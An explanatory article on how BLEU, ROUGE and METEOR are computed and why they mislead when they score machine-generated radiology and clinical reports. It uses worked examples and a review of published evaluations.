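# Why BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR mislead when scoring generated clinical and forensic text

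## How BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR compute a score

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR score a machine-written text by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Each formula counts the wording the two texts share and converts the count into a number, normally between 0 and 1. Computational linguists devised the formulas between 2002 and 2005 for translations and news summaries. Medical researchers later adopted them, and the scores now appear in studies of machine-written radiology reports, clinical notes and hospital summaries, and in some work on forensic reports.

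Radiology is the clearest example of why researchers want an automatic score. To test a program that writes radiology reports, a researcher gives it a chest X-ray from a hospital archive and judges the report it writes. The program's report is the *candidate*, the report a radiologist wrote about the same X-ray is the *reference*, and the X-ray is the *source record*. A radiologist could judge one candidate by reading it, but a test set can contain thousands. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 227,835 studies with a report for each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, count 2,347 studies in its official test set that have a "Findings" section, the part of a report that describes what the images show. A team testing ten versions of its program on those studies would need more than 23,000 expert readings.

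BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are *overlap metrics*, formulas that compute a score in seconds using only the words of the candidate and the reference, without consulting the source record.

### Counting shared words

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. The phrase "no pleural effusion" has three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("no pleural" and "pleural effusion") and one 3-gram. To compare a machine-written candidate with a human-written reference, the software lists the n-grams in each and counts the matches. *Precision* is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate, or the share of the machine's text that also appears in the reference. *Recall* is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, or the share of the human text that the machine reproduced. A candidate with only a few words, all of them in the reference, can have perfect precision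 but very low recall.

Precision based on raw counts is easy to inflate. A candidate that repeats "the" forty times would have a precision of 1 against any reference that contains "the". *Clipping* prevents this by crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" three times, the candidate gets three matches out of forty.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 as a stand-in for human judges of machine translation. Its core is clipped precision, which the software calculates separately for 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. Write $p_n$ for the precision at length $n$. Then

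$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right)$$

The exponential of an average of logarithms is a geometric mean, so one low precision pulls down the whole score. $BP$ is the *brevity penalty*, which offsets the advantage that precision gives short candidates. If $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the reference, $BP$ is 1 when $c \geq r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ when the candidate is shorter. A candidate half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score. Researchers often report BLEU-1 through BLEU-4 side by side, where the number is the length of the longest n-gram in the formula. Plain "BLEU" nearly always means BLEU-4, and many papers multiply it by 100.

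IBM's team had a whole test corpus in mind. They added up matches and n-gram totals over all the sentences before dividing, so the result describes a translation system and says little about any one sentence. They also wanted several references for each sentence, because a sentence has many good translations, and an n-gram counts as a match if any of the references contains it. This is why BLEU has no recall term. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, point out that recall has no clear meaning when a candidate faces several references at once. (Most clinical test sets have only one reference per case.)

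When BLEU scores a single candidate text that shares no four-word run with its reference, $p_4$ is zero, so the whole score is zero however many single words match. Banerjee and Lavie warn that sentence-level BLEU scores "can be meaningless" for this reason. Software usually prevents this by *smoothing*, which replaces the zero count with a small value. Different smoothing methods give different scores.

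### ROUGE

Lin, in *ROUGE*, a 2004 paper on automatic summarisation, turned the fraction around. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and its basic form, ROUGE-N, is n-gram recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. When several references exist, Lin scores the candidate against each one and keeps the best result. His software repeats this with each reference left out in turn and averages the results. This allows a fair comparison with human summarisers, because a person's summary cannot serve as its own reference.

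ROUGE-L drops fixed-length runs. It looks for the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and a candidate of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{LCS}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of recall. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In his tests, Lin made $\beta$ so large that only recall counted. For texts of several sentences, he merges the matches found for each reference sentence across all the candidate's sentences.

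Lin illustrates the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one 2-gram with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L correctly ranks the first higher, at 0.75 against 0.5, but the second still gets half the maximum score despite reversing who killed whom.

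### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR in response to BLEU, which they criticized for omitting recall and for using long n-grams as an indirect check on word order. METEOR therefore matches single words explicitly, pairing each candidate word with at most one reference word.

METEOR pairs words in stages, starting with identical words. Among the words left over, it pairs those with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer". Then it pairs synonyms using WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Banerjee and Lavie call this a "poor-man's synonymy detection" because two words match if any sense of one shares a set with any sense of the other, regardless of what they mean in the sentence. If several pairings have the same number of pairs, METEOR picks the one in which the fewest pairs cross.

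From the pairs it computes precision $P$ and recall $R$ for single words and combines them in a harmonic mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

Word order enters through a penalty. The software groups the matched words into *chunks*, stretches that run consecutively in both texts, and computes

$$\text{Penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\,(1-\text{Penalty})$$

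All six words of the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" match the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". The matches form two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", so METEOR's penalty is about 0.02. If no two matched words were adjacent in both texts, the penalty would reach its maximum and halve the score. Banerjee and Lavie chose the constants by hand after experiments on development data, and later versions make them adjustable.

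### Testing a metric against human ratings

The inventors of all three metrics tested them in the same general way. People rated a set of texts, the software scored the same texts, and the researchers used a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how far the scores and ratings rose and fell together. *Pearson's* coefficient measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line. *Spearman's* applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order matters. *Kendall's* takes every pair of texts and subtracts the share that the metric and raters put in opposite order from the share they put in the same order. Its tau-b variant adjusts for ties.

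How to interpret the coefficient depends on what each point represents. In *system-level* agreement, each point is a whole system, with its average metric score and average human rating. In *report-level* agreement (called sentence-level in translation), each point is a single text. Averaging over hundreds of texts cancels out much of the error, so a metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable for any one report.

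In Banerjee and Lavie's own tests, METEOR agreed with human judges much more closely on whole systems than on single sentences. They used English translations of 920 Chinese sentences and 664 Arabic ones, with four references for each sentence and two judges who rated adequacy and fluency from one to five. Across the seven systems that translated from Chinese, METEOR's system-level Pearson correlation with the judges was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. Recall of single words alone reached 0.941. Sentence by sentence, METEOR's correlation fell to 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on the Arabic, partly because the judges often disagreed over a single sentence. With ratings that a group at the MITRE Corporation had normalised to reduce this noise, the correlations rose to 0.365 and 0.403, which is still weak. The sentence-level correlation is the relevant one for a doctor, who needs the particular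 report they are reading to be right.

The evidence for BLEU and ROUGE came from system averages. Papineni's team compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, three by machines and two by people. Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. On the 2002 data, which included 295 rated 100-word summaries of single documents from each of 14 systems, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both correlated with the human scores at 0.99. On the 2001 data, with half as many summaries per system, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.83.

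ROUGE correlated less well with human scores on summaries of several documents. With a single reference, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49, 0.62 and 0.50 in the three years of 100-word contests, and the first two values fall just short of the significance thresholds that Lin gives for samples of that size. A hospital discharge summary condenses many notes written over days, so it looks more like this task than the one where ROUGE reached 0.99. The human scores came from DUC judges, who estimated how much of one human summary's content each candidate covered. They had no instruction to look for false statements in the rest of the candidate.

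A report-level correlation can be computed in more than one way. Xu and colleagues had radiologists count the errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 studies. They computed Kendall's tau-b once over all 194,376 possible pairs of reports, including pairs about different patients' X-rays, and once over only pairs of candidates for the same study. BLEU's correlation with the number of significant errors was 0.03 across all pairs, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.15 within studies. A negative correlation is desirable because higher scores should go with fewer errors.

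### One name, many settings

BLEU scores from different papers are usually not comparable. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes BLEU as a family of methods whose settings often go unreported. One setting is the number of references. Post scored the same English-to-Finnish output at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, on the 100-point scale. Another is *tokenisation*, how software splits text into words and punctuation. Switching between common tokenisation schemes changed the score of the same system by about one point on average, and by 1.8 points for German to English. Ignoring capitalisation added another 0.4 to 1.2 points under the standard scheme. Post notes that such differences often exceed the gains that papers report for new methods. He could not always determine which settings several famous translation papers had used. To address this, he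 introduced SacreBLEU, a program that handles the reference text itself and prints a record of every setting.

ROUGE scores also depend on choices that researchers make. They can report recall, precision or F1, and they can stem the words or delete common ones such as "the" and "of" before scoring. In Lin's multi-document test from 2001, deleting common words raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 with human scores from 0.48 to 0.86.

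These differences also appear in medical papers. *Automated Radiological Report Generation from Breast Ultrasound Images*, from February 2026, describes ROUGE-L as capturing both precision and recall, but its formula divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the reference alone, which gives only recall. *Balancing privacy and performance*, from August 2026, uses the F1 version. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026) tabulate 14 studies of report generators, but the BLEU scores are hard to compare because some teams reported only BLEU-2, some only BLEU-4, and others BLEU-1 through BLEU-4.

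Papers still build comparison tables from such scores, and some of the tables contain errors. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, a 2025 review, ranks models on MIMIC-CXR and bolds one model's BLEU-4 of 0.95 as the best in its column, although the same model's BLEU-1 is 0.346. Every shared four-word run consists of shared single words, so on texts of this length BLEU-4 cannot be much higher than BLEU-1, and the entry is probably a typo for 0.095. Fixed thresholds are also unreliable. *KeyCap3D*, a 2026 paper on describing three-dimensional scans, reports a BLEU-1 of 0.54 on 20 test samples and calls it "excellent" because it exceeds 0.5, but the BLEU-4 of the same outputs is 0.23.

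### Use in current medical research

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies that used large language models to summarise clinical text. Of these, 24 used ROUGE and eight used BLEU. Ten relied on automatic scores alone, without human review of the output. Xu and colleagues report that ROUGE and BLEU are also still among the most common ways to score generated radiology reports.

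The 30 studies date from before July 2024, but newer papers still use these metrics. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, from November 2025, scores summaries of stroke operations with three versions of ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, which compares word meanings as a language model represents them. *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, also from 2025, reports a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.06 against the physicians' summaries. *DiffVP* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a program that writes reports on CT scans. The first result in its abstract is a gain in average BLEU of 10.98 points on one benchmark and 4.36 on another.

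One recent count looks lower. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, found BLEU or ROUGE in only four of the 13 studies they audited. They warn against reading this as a rate for the field, and most of the 13 models do not write reports. *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax Detection*, published in October 2026, gives a better idea of how firmly the convention holds. Its plan for future evaluation combines radiologists' ratings with BLEU-4 and ROUGE. Under this plan, three radiologists will first write reference reports on at least 100 CT slices for the metrics to use.

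## Shared wording and correct content

None of the formulas for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR has a term for whether the candidate is true. The case against using them on clinical text is a short argument:

1. An overlap score depends only on which words match and how the matches line up.
2. In a clinical report, one word can change what the doctor should do.
3. Radiologists have many correct ways to word the same finding.
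4. So a candidate can share almost every word with the reference and be dangerously wrong, or share few and be right.

BLEU and ROUGE score generated text by the wording it shares with a reference text. METEOR does too, but it also accepts stems and synonyms as matches. Every word counts the same. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on a model that interprets radiology images, leaves BLEU and ROUGE out of its evaluation because a phrase such as "no evidence of" reverses a diagnosis, but its words count no more than the words around them.

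*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on clinicians and published guidelines to define a *clinically significant error* as one that could change how a patient is treated. In its examples, changing a word or two is often enough. Changing "no pneumothoraces" to "right pneumothorax" could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube in a patient who needs treatment for heart failure. If a report on lung cancer places a tumour in the "left and right" apex instead of the right one, the cancer appears to have spread to the other lung, and the surgeon may decide not to operate. Calling a 3 cm mass "very large" can also lead the surgeon not to operate. Writing that fluid in the lungs has "worsened" when it has improved may lead to higher drug doses and a stay in intensive care.

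Examples of the third step are also easy to find. "Cardiomegaly" means an enlarged heart, and a "breathing tube" is an endotracheal tube. In *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited reports about CT scans of the heart's arteries. They replaced half of the words for degree with percentages, so that "severe stenosis" (a severe narrowing) might become "80% stenosis". Most of the 13 existing metrics tested gave the edited reports lower scores, although a cardiologist would normally act on both wordings in the same way.

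The argument proves only that a score can fail to reflect whether a text is correct. Researchers have to measure how often this happens, because it depends on the mistakes programs make and the wording they use.

### One sentence, three candidates

Suppose the reference is this sentence from a chest X-ray report: "there is a moderate left pleural effusion with no evidence of pneumothorax". A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space, which can make the lung collapse.

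Now compare three candidates. One changes "left" to "right". Another drops "no", so the patient now has a pneumothorax. The third is a correct paraphrase in the clipped style many radiologists use: "moderate effusion on the left pneumothorax absent", with the punctuation removed. (In a chest X-ray report, an effusion "on the left" is a pleural one.)

| | "left" becomes "right" | "no" dropped | Correct paraphrase |
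|---|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 11 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching 2-grams | 9 of 11 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| Matching 3-grams | 7 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 5 |
| Matching 4-grams | 5 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.913 | 0.490 |
| **BLEU-4** | **0.735** | **0.743** | **0** |
| Longest common subsequence | 11 words | 11 words | 3 words |
| **ROUGE-L (F1)** | **0.917** | **0.957** | **0.316** |
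| METEOR chunks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **METEOR** (exact matches only) | **0.91** | **0.92** | **0.17** |

In the sentence with the wrong side, the word "right" prevents one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams from matching. The four precisions multiply to 0.292, and the fourth root of that is 0.735. In the sentence missing "no", every word occurs in the reference, so single-word precision is perfect. This sentence loses points only for the n-grams that span the gap and for being one word short, which triggers the brevity penalty. All three metrics score the sentence missing "no" slightly higher than the one with the wrong side.

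The paraphrase shares four words with the reference: "moderate", "effusion", "left" and "pneumothorax". No two of them are adjacent in both texts, so BLEU has no matching word pairs and unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero. Adding one to the counts for the longer n-grams, a common form of smoothing, raises it to 0.11. ROUGE-L counts only three of the shared words, because "left" and "effusion" appear in the opposite order. METEOR's mean of precision and recall is 0.348, but the fragmentation penalty halves it because each matched word is its own chunk. A method that counted clinically significant errors would rank the paraphrase first.

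In the same example, changing "moderate" to "large" misstates the amount of fluid and changing it to "medium" does not, but both changes give a BLEU-4 of 0.735 and a ROUGE-L of 0.917. If the last word changes from "pneumothorax" to "pneumonia", the report no longer rules out a collapsed lung, but BLEU-4 is 0.904, much higher than when the report names the wrong side. The score is higher only because the last word of a text belongs to a single 4-gram, while a word in the middle belongs to four.

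The length of the surrounding text affects the scores even more. If the reference were just "moderate left pleural effusion", a candidate with "right" in place of "left" would get a BLEU-4 of 0 and a ROUGE-L of 0.75. In the middle of an otherwise identical 60-word report, the same mistake is just as dangerous to the patient but gives about 0.96 and 0.98.

### Harmful and harmless rewrites

Li and colleagues tested the same idea on real reports. They took 50 random reports from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from ReXVal, a collection in which six radiologists had counted the errors in candidate reports. DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, rewrote the reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as location, severity or negation. Half of the rewrites contained a clinically significant error and half differed in a way that would not affect care. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs of original and rewritten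 reports.

In the table, the harmful rewrites scored higher on average than the harmless ones. Each cell gives the mean score for harmful rewrites, then for harmless ones, on a 100-point scale. The last column gives BERTScore, which uses a language model.

| Aspect changed | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 83.0 / 24.9 | 88.7 / 46.6 | 90.6 / 49.2 | 97.7 / 88.9 |
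| Location, stated inaccurately | 88.0 / 57.2 | 94.2 / 71.9 | 96.3 / 79.9 | 99.5 / 94.5 |
| Size or distance | 91.6 / 49.1 | 95.8 / 71.5 | 97.2 / 82.0 | 99.1 / 93.8 |
| Change over time, stated inaccurately | 86.2 / 29.8 | 91.3 / 54.5 | 94.2 / 60.0 | 98.4 / 91.3 |
| All 400 pairs | 78.5 / 41.9 | 87.9 / 66.0 | 89.4 / 70.2 | 97.3 / 93.0 |

In every cell, the first number is high and the second is low, the opposite of what a metric that tracked clinical meaning would produce.

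The design of the test raises a serious objection to taking the gap at face value. Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs, so that the error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs they cut the surrounding text, sometimes leaving only the altered phrase, so that metrics would not score high merely because most of the report was unchanged. As the 60-word example shows, unchanged text raises an overlap score whatever the edit. The design therefore raises the scores of the harmful rewrites relative to the harmless ones for a reason unrelated to harm.

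The mean BLEU for harmless inaccuracies about severity is exactly 0.00, which suggests how strong this effect is. In one of the paper's examples, "severe cardiomegaly" becomes "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly". The original is two words long, so it has no four-word run to match, and BLEU-4 without smoothing must be zero.

So the test can't show how much higher a wrong report would score than a correct paraphrase of the same length, or even that it would score higher. What survives is the left-hand number in each cell. A real candidate is a whole report, and in whole or nearly whole reports a clinically significant error cost very little. For errors of size or distance, such as turning a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one, the average loss was about 8 points of BLEU and 3 of METEOR. (Each figure for a single aspect rests on ten pairs, so small differences between rows mean little.)

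In the same paper, Li and colleagues took four reference reports and made five versions of each, ordered by severity: a change of style, a minor factual slip, a single significant error, several significant errors, and a self-contradiction. Scores should fall at every step. For every metric, they fell from the style change to the minor slip, rose at the single significant error, fell at several significant errors, and rose again at the self-contradiction. Li and colleagues attribute both rises to the amount of text changed, since the minor slips altered more words than the single significant error, and a contradiction needs only one added sentence. Four reports are a very small sample, and changing more words for a smaller error repeats the problem with the rewriting test. But the explanation fits the formulas, which depend on how much of the text has changed.

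### Opposite meanings with the same context

A fairer test is to write a synonymous version and an opposite version of the same text and score both against the original, so that neither version benefits from extra unchanged context. *RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 847 radiology texts, using the language model Mixtral 8x7B to write both versions. A metric passes a case if it scores the synonymous version higher than the opposite one. BLEU passed 11.9% of cases, ROUGE-L 11.7% and METEOR 16.8%.

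Those figures are far below the 50% expected by chance. A plausible reason is that a model can reverse a sentence by adding or deleting "no", whereas it tends to replace words throughout when asked for synonyms. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found rates much closer to 50% in the same material, after excluding 248 cases, including rewrites that had failed to keep or reverse the meaning and texts that did not describe imaging findings. In the remaining 599, the synonymous version scored higher than the reversed one in 48.9% of cases with BLEU-4, 47.3% with ROUGE-L and 52.4% with METEOR.

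Removing bad cases can't account for the whole difference. Yang and colleagues count 293 passes for BLEU-4 among their 599 cases, while 11.9% of the original 847 is only about 100. The two teams must have computed the scores differently somewhere, perhaps in the settings that so often go unreported. The safer reading is the milder one: given a sentence that keeps the meaning and a sentence that reverses it, overlap metrics pick the right one about half the time. (Yang and colleagues count ties as failures, which may lower BLEU-4 a little, since two short texts can both score zero.)

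Yang and colleagues also built a larger test from 2,448 hospital reports, with five versions of increasing severity. The mildest version only rewords the report. The next two turn one and then two abnormal findings into normal ones, the fourth makes every abnormal finding normal, and the last inverts every statement, so healthy organs also become diseased. All five versions include random synonym changes, which makes it harder for a metric to succeed just by detecting which text was edited.

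Scores from overlap metrics partly matched this order. Kendall's tau-b between the intended order and the scores was 0.42 for BLEU-4 and METEOR and 0.35 for ROUGE-L. Single-word BLEU reached 0.56, higher than GREEN, a metric that uses a language model trained to find errors in radiology reports. Each additional false statement changes more words, so word overlap gives some information about how much of a report is wrong.

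Yang and colleagues tested the metrics on five versions of each report, ranked from best to worst. The worst version, with its findings fully inverted, should score below the version with every abnormality erased, but it scored higher in 65% of cases with BLEU-1, 60% with METEOR and 56% with ROUGE-L. The inverted report shares many disease words with the reference, even though the two attach those words to opposite findings. ROUGE-L ranked all five versions correctly for only 2.5% of reports, METEOR for 5.8% and BLEU-4 for 8.0%. Yang and colleagues designed the test alongside their own metric, and its edits match the units that their metric scores, so the test is a poor guide to how much better their metric is. That bias doesn't explain why an inverted report outscores an incomplete one.

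### Why synonyms and embeddings do not fix it

METEOR matches synonyms, but this does not help with the paraphrase in the pleural effusion example. The paraphrase's unmatched words are "on", "the" and "absent", and none of them is a synonym of an unmatched word in the reference. "Absent" means the same as "no evidence of" here, but METEOR matches words one to one. For the same reason, it can match at most one word of "heart enlargement", an example from *RadSight*, with "cardiomegaly".

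Synonym matching also does not detect false statements, and it can raise the scores of texts that contain them. Vitalab's online review of evaluation metrics compares a reference that reports pneumonia and no pleural effusion with a candidate that reports an infection and a small effusion. Counting "infection" and "pneumonia" as synonyms raises the candidate's METEOR score from 0.32 to 0.38, even though the candidate reports an effusion that the reference rules out. A better medical dictionary would help with correct paraphrases, but if the candidate had "right" where the reference has "left", that would still be one unmatched word out of twelve.

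*BERTScore* goes further and drops the requirement that words match. A language model, usually BERT, turns each word or word fragment (a token) into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings. BERTScore measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate token and its closest reference token, and recall is the average similarity between each reference token and its closest candidate token. The usual score is the F1 of the two. As Xu and colleagues note, this makes BERTScore more tolerant of different wording than n-gram counts are.

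Averaging word similarities undermines BERTScore. If "right" had no similarity to any word in the reference sentence and the other eleven words matched perfectly, the average would still be 0.917, the same as ROUGE-L. In practice the loss is likely to be smaller, because "left" and "right" appear in nearly identical contexts and a language model learns embeddings from contexts. Vitalab argues the opposite, that BERTScore strongly penalises the invented effusion because contextual embeddings capture negation. But its score of about 0.3 is calculated from illustrative similarity values, and measured scores are very different.

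In the test by Li and colleagues, BERTScore averaged 97.3 for harmful rewrites and 93.0 for harmless ones. It therefore tolerates rewording much better than BLEU does, but it barely penalizes serious errors. The uneven context affects this comparison too. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) also found that rephrasing lowers scores on the overlap metrics. They then had a language model insert factual errors into reference reports on chest CT scans. With multiple errors in a report, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02, the smallest drop of the eight metrics they tested, while GREEN fell by 0.61.

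In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) edited reports on MRI scans of the lower spine in several ways. Reversing findings by adding or removing a negation lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, and moving a finding to the wrong vertebral level lowered it by 5.3%. Purely structural changes, such as adding a standard header or repeating sentences, lowered it by 11.5%. Paraphrasing also lowered it by 6.6%, but that figure deserves less weight because Palau and colleagues treat "disc bulge" and "disc protrusion" as equivalent. Spine specialists distinguish the two because a protrusion, unlike a bulge, is a form of herniation.

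The benchmark also shows how little BERTScore separates good reports from bad ones. It included MAIRA-2, a model Microsoft built for chest X-rays. In the published sample output, MAIRA-2 responds to a scan of the lower back by reporting that the lungs are "well expanded and clear". Its average BERTScore on that set of scans was 89.7, compared with 91.6 for the best model.

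## What a reference report can stand for

A score for a generated report could measure how closely the report resembles one radiologist's report, how well it agrees with the scan, or how much it helps the doctor who reads it. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR measure only the resemblance. Researchers who use them to compare programs assume that the radiologist's report is a good stand-in for the scan and for the doctor's needs.

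A generated report's agreement with the X-ray, its usefulness to the doctor and its similarity to the reference can easily differ. Suppose a doctor in intensive care orders a chest X-ray to check the position of a breathing tube, and the patient's heart is also slightly enlarged. The radiologist's report, which serves as the reference, describes the tube and leaves out the heart. A generated report that mentions both agrees better with the X-ray and is at least as useful to the doctor, but it is less similar to the reference.

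### Findings missing from the reference

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, measured how often radiologists leave out findings. Two radiologists re-read X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and looked for three conditions. The original report did not mention an enlarged heart in 14 of the 32 cases (43.8%) where at least one of them saw it. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the figure was 21 of 55 (38.2%), and for pleural effusion it was 16 of 142 (11.3%). These rates are probably too high, because a "probably present" from one reader counted as a finding. Even so, a program that correctly reports an enlarged heart will often lose points because the reference report omits it.

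*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing a candidate report with its reference cannot reveal a finding that both omit. Such shared omissions are likely because programs learn to write reports from the same kind of archive that supplies the references.

RadRef drops the reference and compares the candidate report with the X-ray. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each of 69 findings is present, and another model marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the candidate. RadRef raises the candidate's score for claims that fit the estimates and lowers it for claims that contradict them. On ReXVal, when two reports on the same X-ray omitted different numbers of findings, RadRef scored the more complete one higher in 70.2% of cases, against 51.9% for ROUGE-L and 49.1% for BLEU-4, excluding ties in each metric's scores. RadRef is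 limited by the accuracy of the vision-language model's reading, which, like a reference report, is an imperfect stand-in for the X-ray.

References can also be wrong. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, cite a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology in which reviewers found radiologists' reports clinically acceptable 79.6% of the time. Some of the remaining fifth reflects disagreement among experts about the right report, but some must be due to error. When a reference contains a mistake, a candidate that repeats it scores higher than one that gets the finding right.

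### One hospital's style

Radiologists differ in how much they write and in their choice of words. One lists every normal finding, and another writes "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects scores. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote reference reports in 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings, adding headings, or replacing terms with near-synonyms, and checked each rewrite for changes in clinical meaning. Thirteen radiologists reviewed a sample of 480 pairs and found only six in which the two versions could lead a doctor to different decisions.

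Jeong and colleagues then scored nine report generators against both sets of references. On MIMIC-CXR, a model called Libra beat another called CheXOne on RadCliQ, a composite metric that includes BLEU. With the same reports and the rewritten references, CheXOne was significantly ahead in six of the 12 styles, the two tied in four, and Libra kept its lead in two. Some pairs of models also switched order on BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L, including pairs where the difference was larger than the statistical noise.

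Some of these shifts come down to a single habit. On one dataset, the model MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. When the rewritten references merged "heart size" and "mediastinal contours" into "cardiomediastinal silhouette", MedVersa's RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13. (One of the 12 styles moves findings between sections of the report. Since Jeong and colleagues scored only the Findings section, that style exaggerates the effect, as they acknowledge.)

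Style also makes it hard to interpret a drop in scores at a new hospital. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) trained a model on reports from one San Francisco hospital to write the impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report. They tested it on reports from that hospital and a second one. On a 100-point scale, ROUGE-L fell from 46.5 at the first hospital to 40.7 at the second for CT, and from 51.0 to 24.6 for ultrasound. The scores alone can't show whether the model made more mistakes at the second hospital or the radiologists there simply write differently.

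### Earlier scans that the program never saw

Radiologists usually compare a scan with the patient's previous ones. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The share that refers to an earlier exam is somewhat lower, because a phrase like "bony change" contains a keyword but only describes the bone.

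Many report generators receive only the current X-ray. If the reference reads "Cardiac size is unchanged", the generator can match the whole sentence only by inventing a comparison with an earlier X-ray. "Cardiac size is normal" may be true, but it matches only three of the four words.

Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students remove these comparisons with earlier exams from 2,192 test reports. They could delete "no interval change from prior CT", but they had to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), GPT-4 did similar editing on MIMIC-CXR reports, and some reports lost a whole section because every line in it depended on an earlier exam. The other solution is to give the program the earlier scans, as Harrison.ai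 does with Harrison.Rad 1.5.

### Long reports and short answers

Most of a typical chest X-ray report describes normal findings. The table uses invented counts to show how this affects scores. The reference has 100 words, with 90 in routine normal statements and 10 describing a lung nodule that may be cancer.

| Candidate (invented) | Words | Matching words | ROUGE-1 (F1) | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
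| Copies the routine statements and misses the nodule | 90 | 90 | 0.947 | 0.895 |
| Describes the nodule exactly and words the normal findings differently | 100 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Describes only the nodule | 10 | 10 | 0.182 | 0.0001 |

The candidate that misses the possible cancer gets by far the highest scores. Adding routine text would raise them further, as it did for the candidate that named the wrong side in the 60-word report.

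F1 does not change when the two texts swap places. ROUGE-1 would therefore still be 0.947, with the same ten words unmatched, if the radiologist had missed the nodule and the program had found it, or if the program had made it up.

Real data show the same effect. Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, estimated that about 76% of sentences in IU X-ray, a public set of chest X-ray reports, describe no abnormality. They wrote one all-normal report from common sentences and submitted it for every patient. It beat two of four published systems on BLEU (averaged over BLEU-1 to BLEU-4) and two of four on ROUGE-L, although it could not detect any disease. In their worked example, a patient has an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs. An all-normal report scores 0.676 on ROUGE-L even though it gets both findings wrong and only its third sentence,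 on pneumothorax and effusion, is right.

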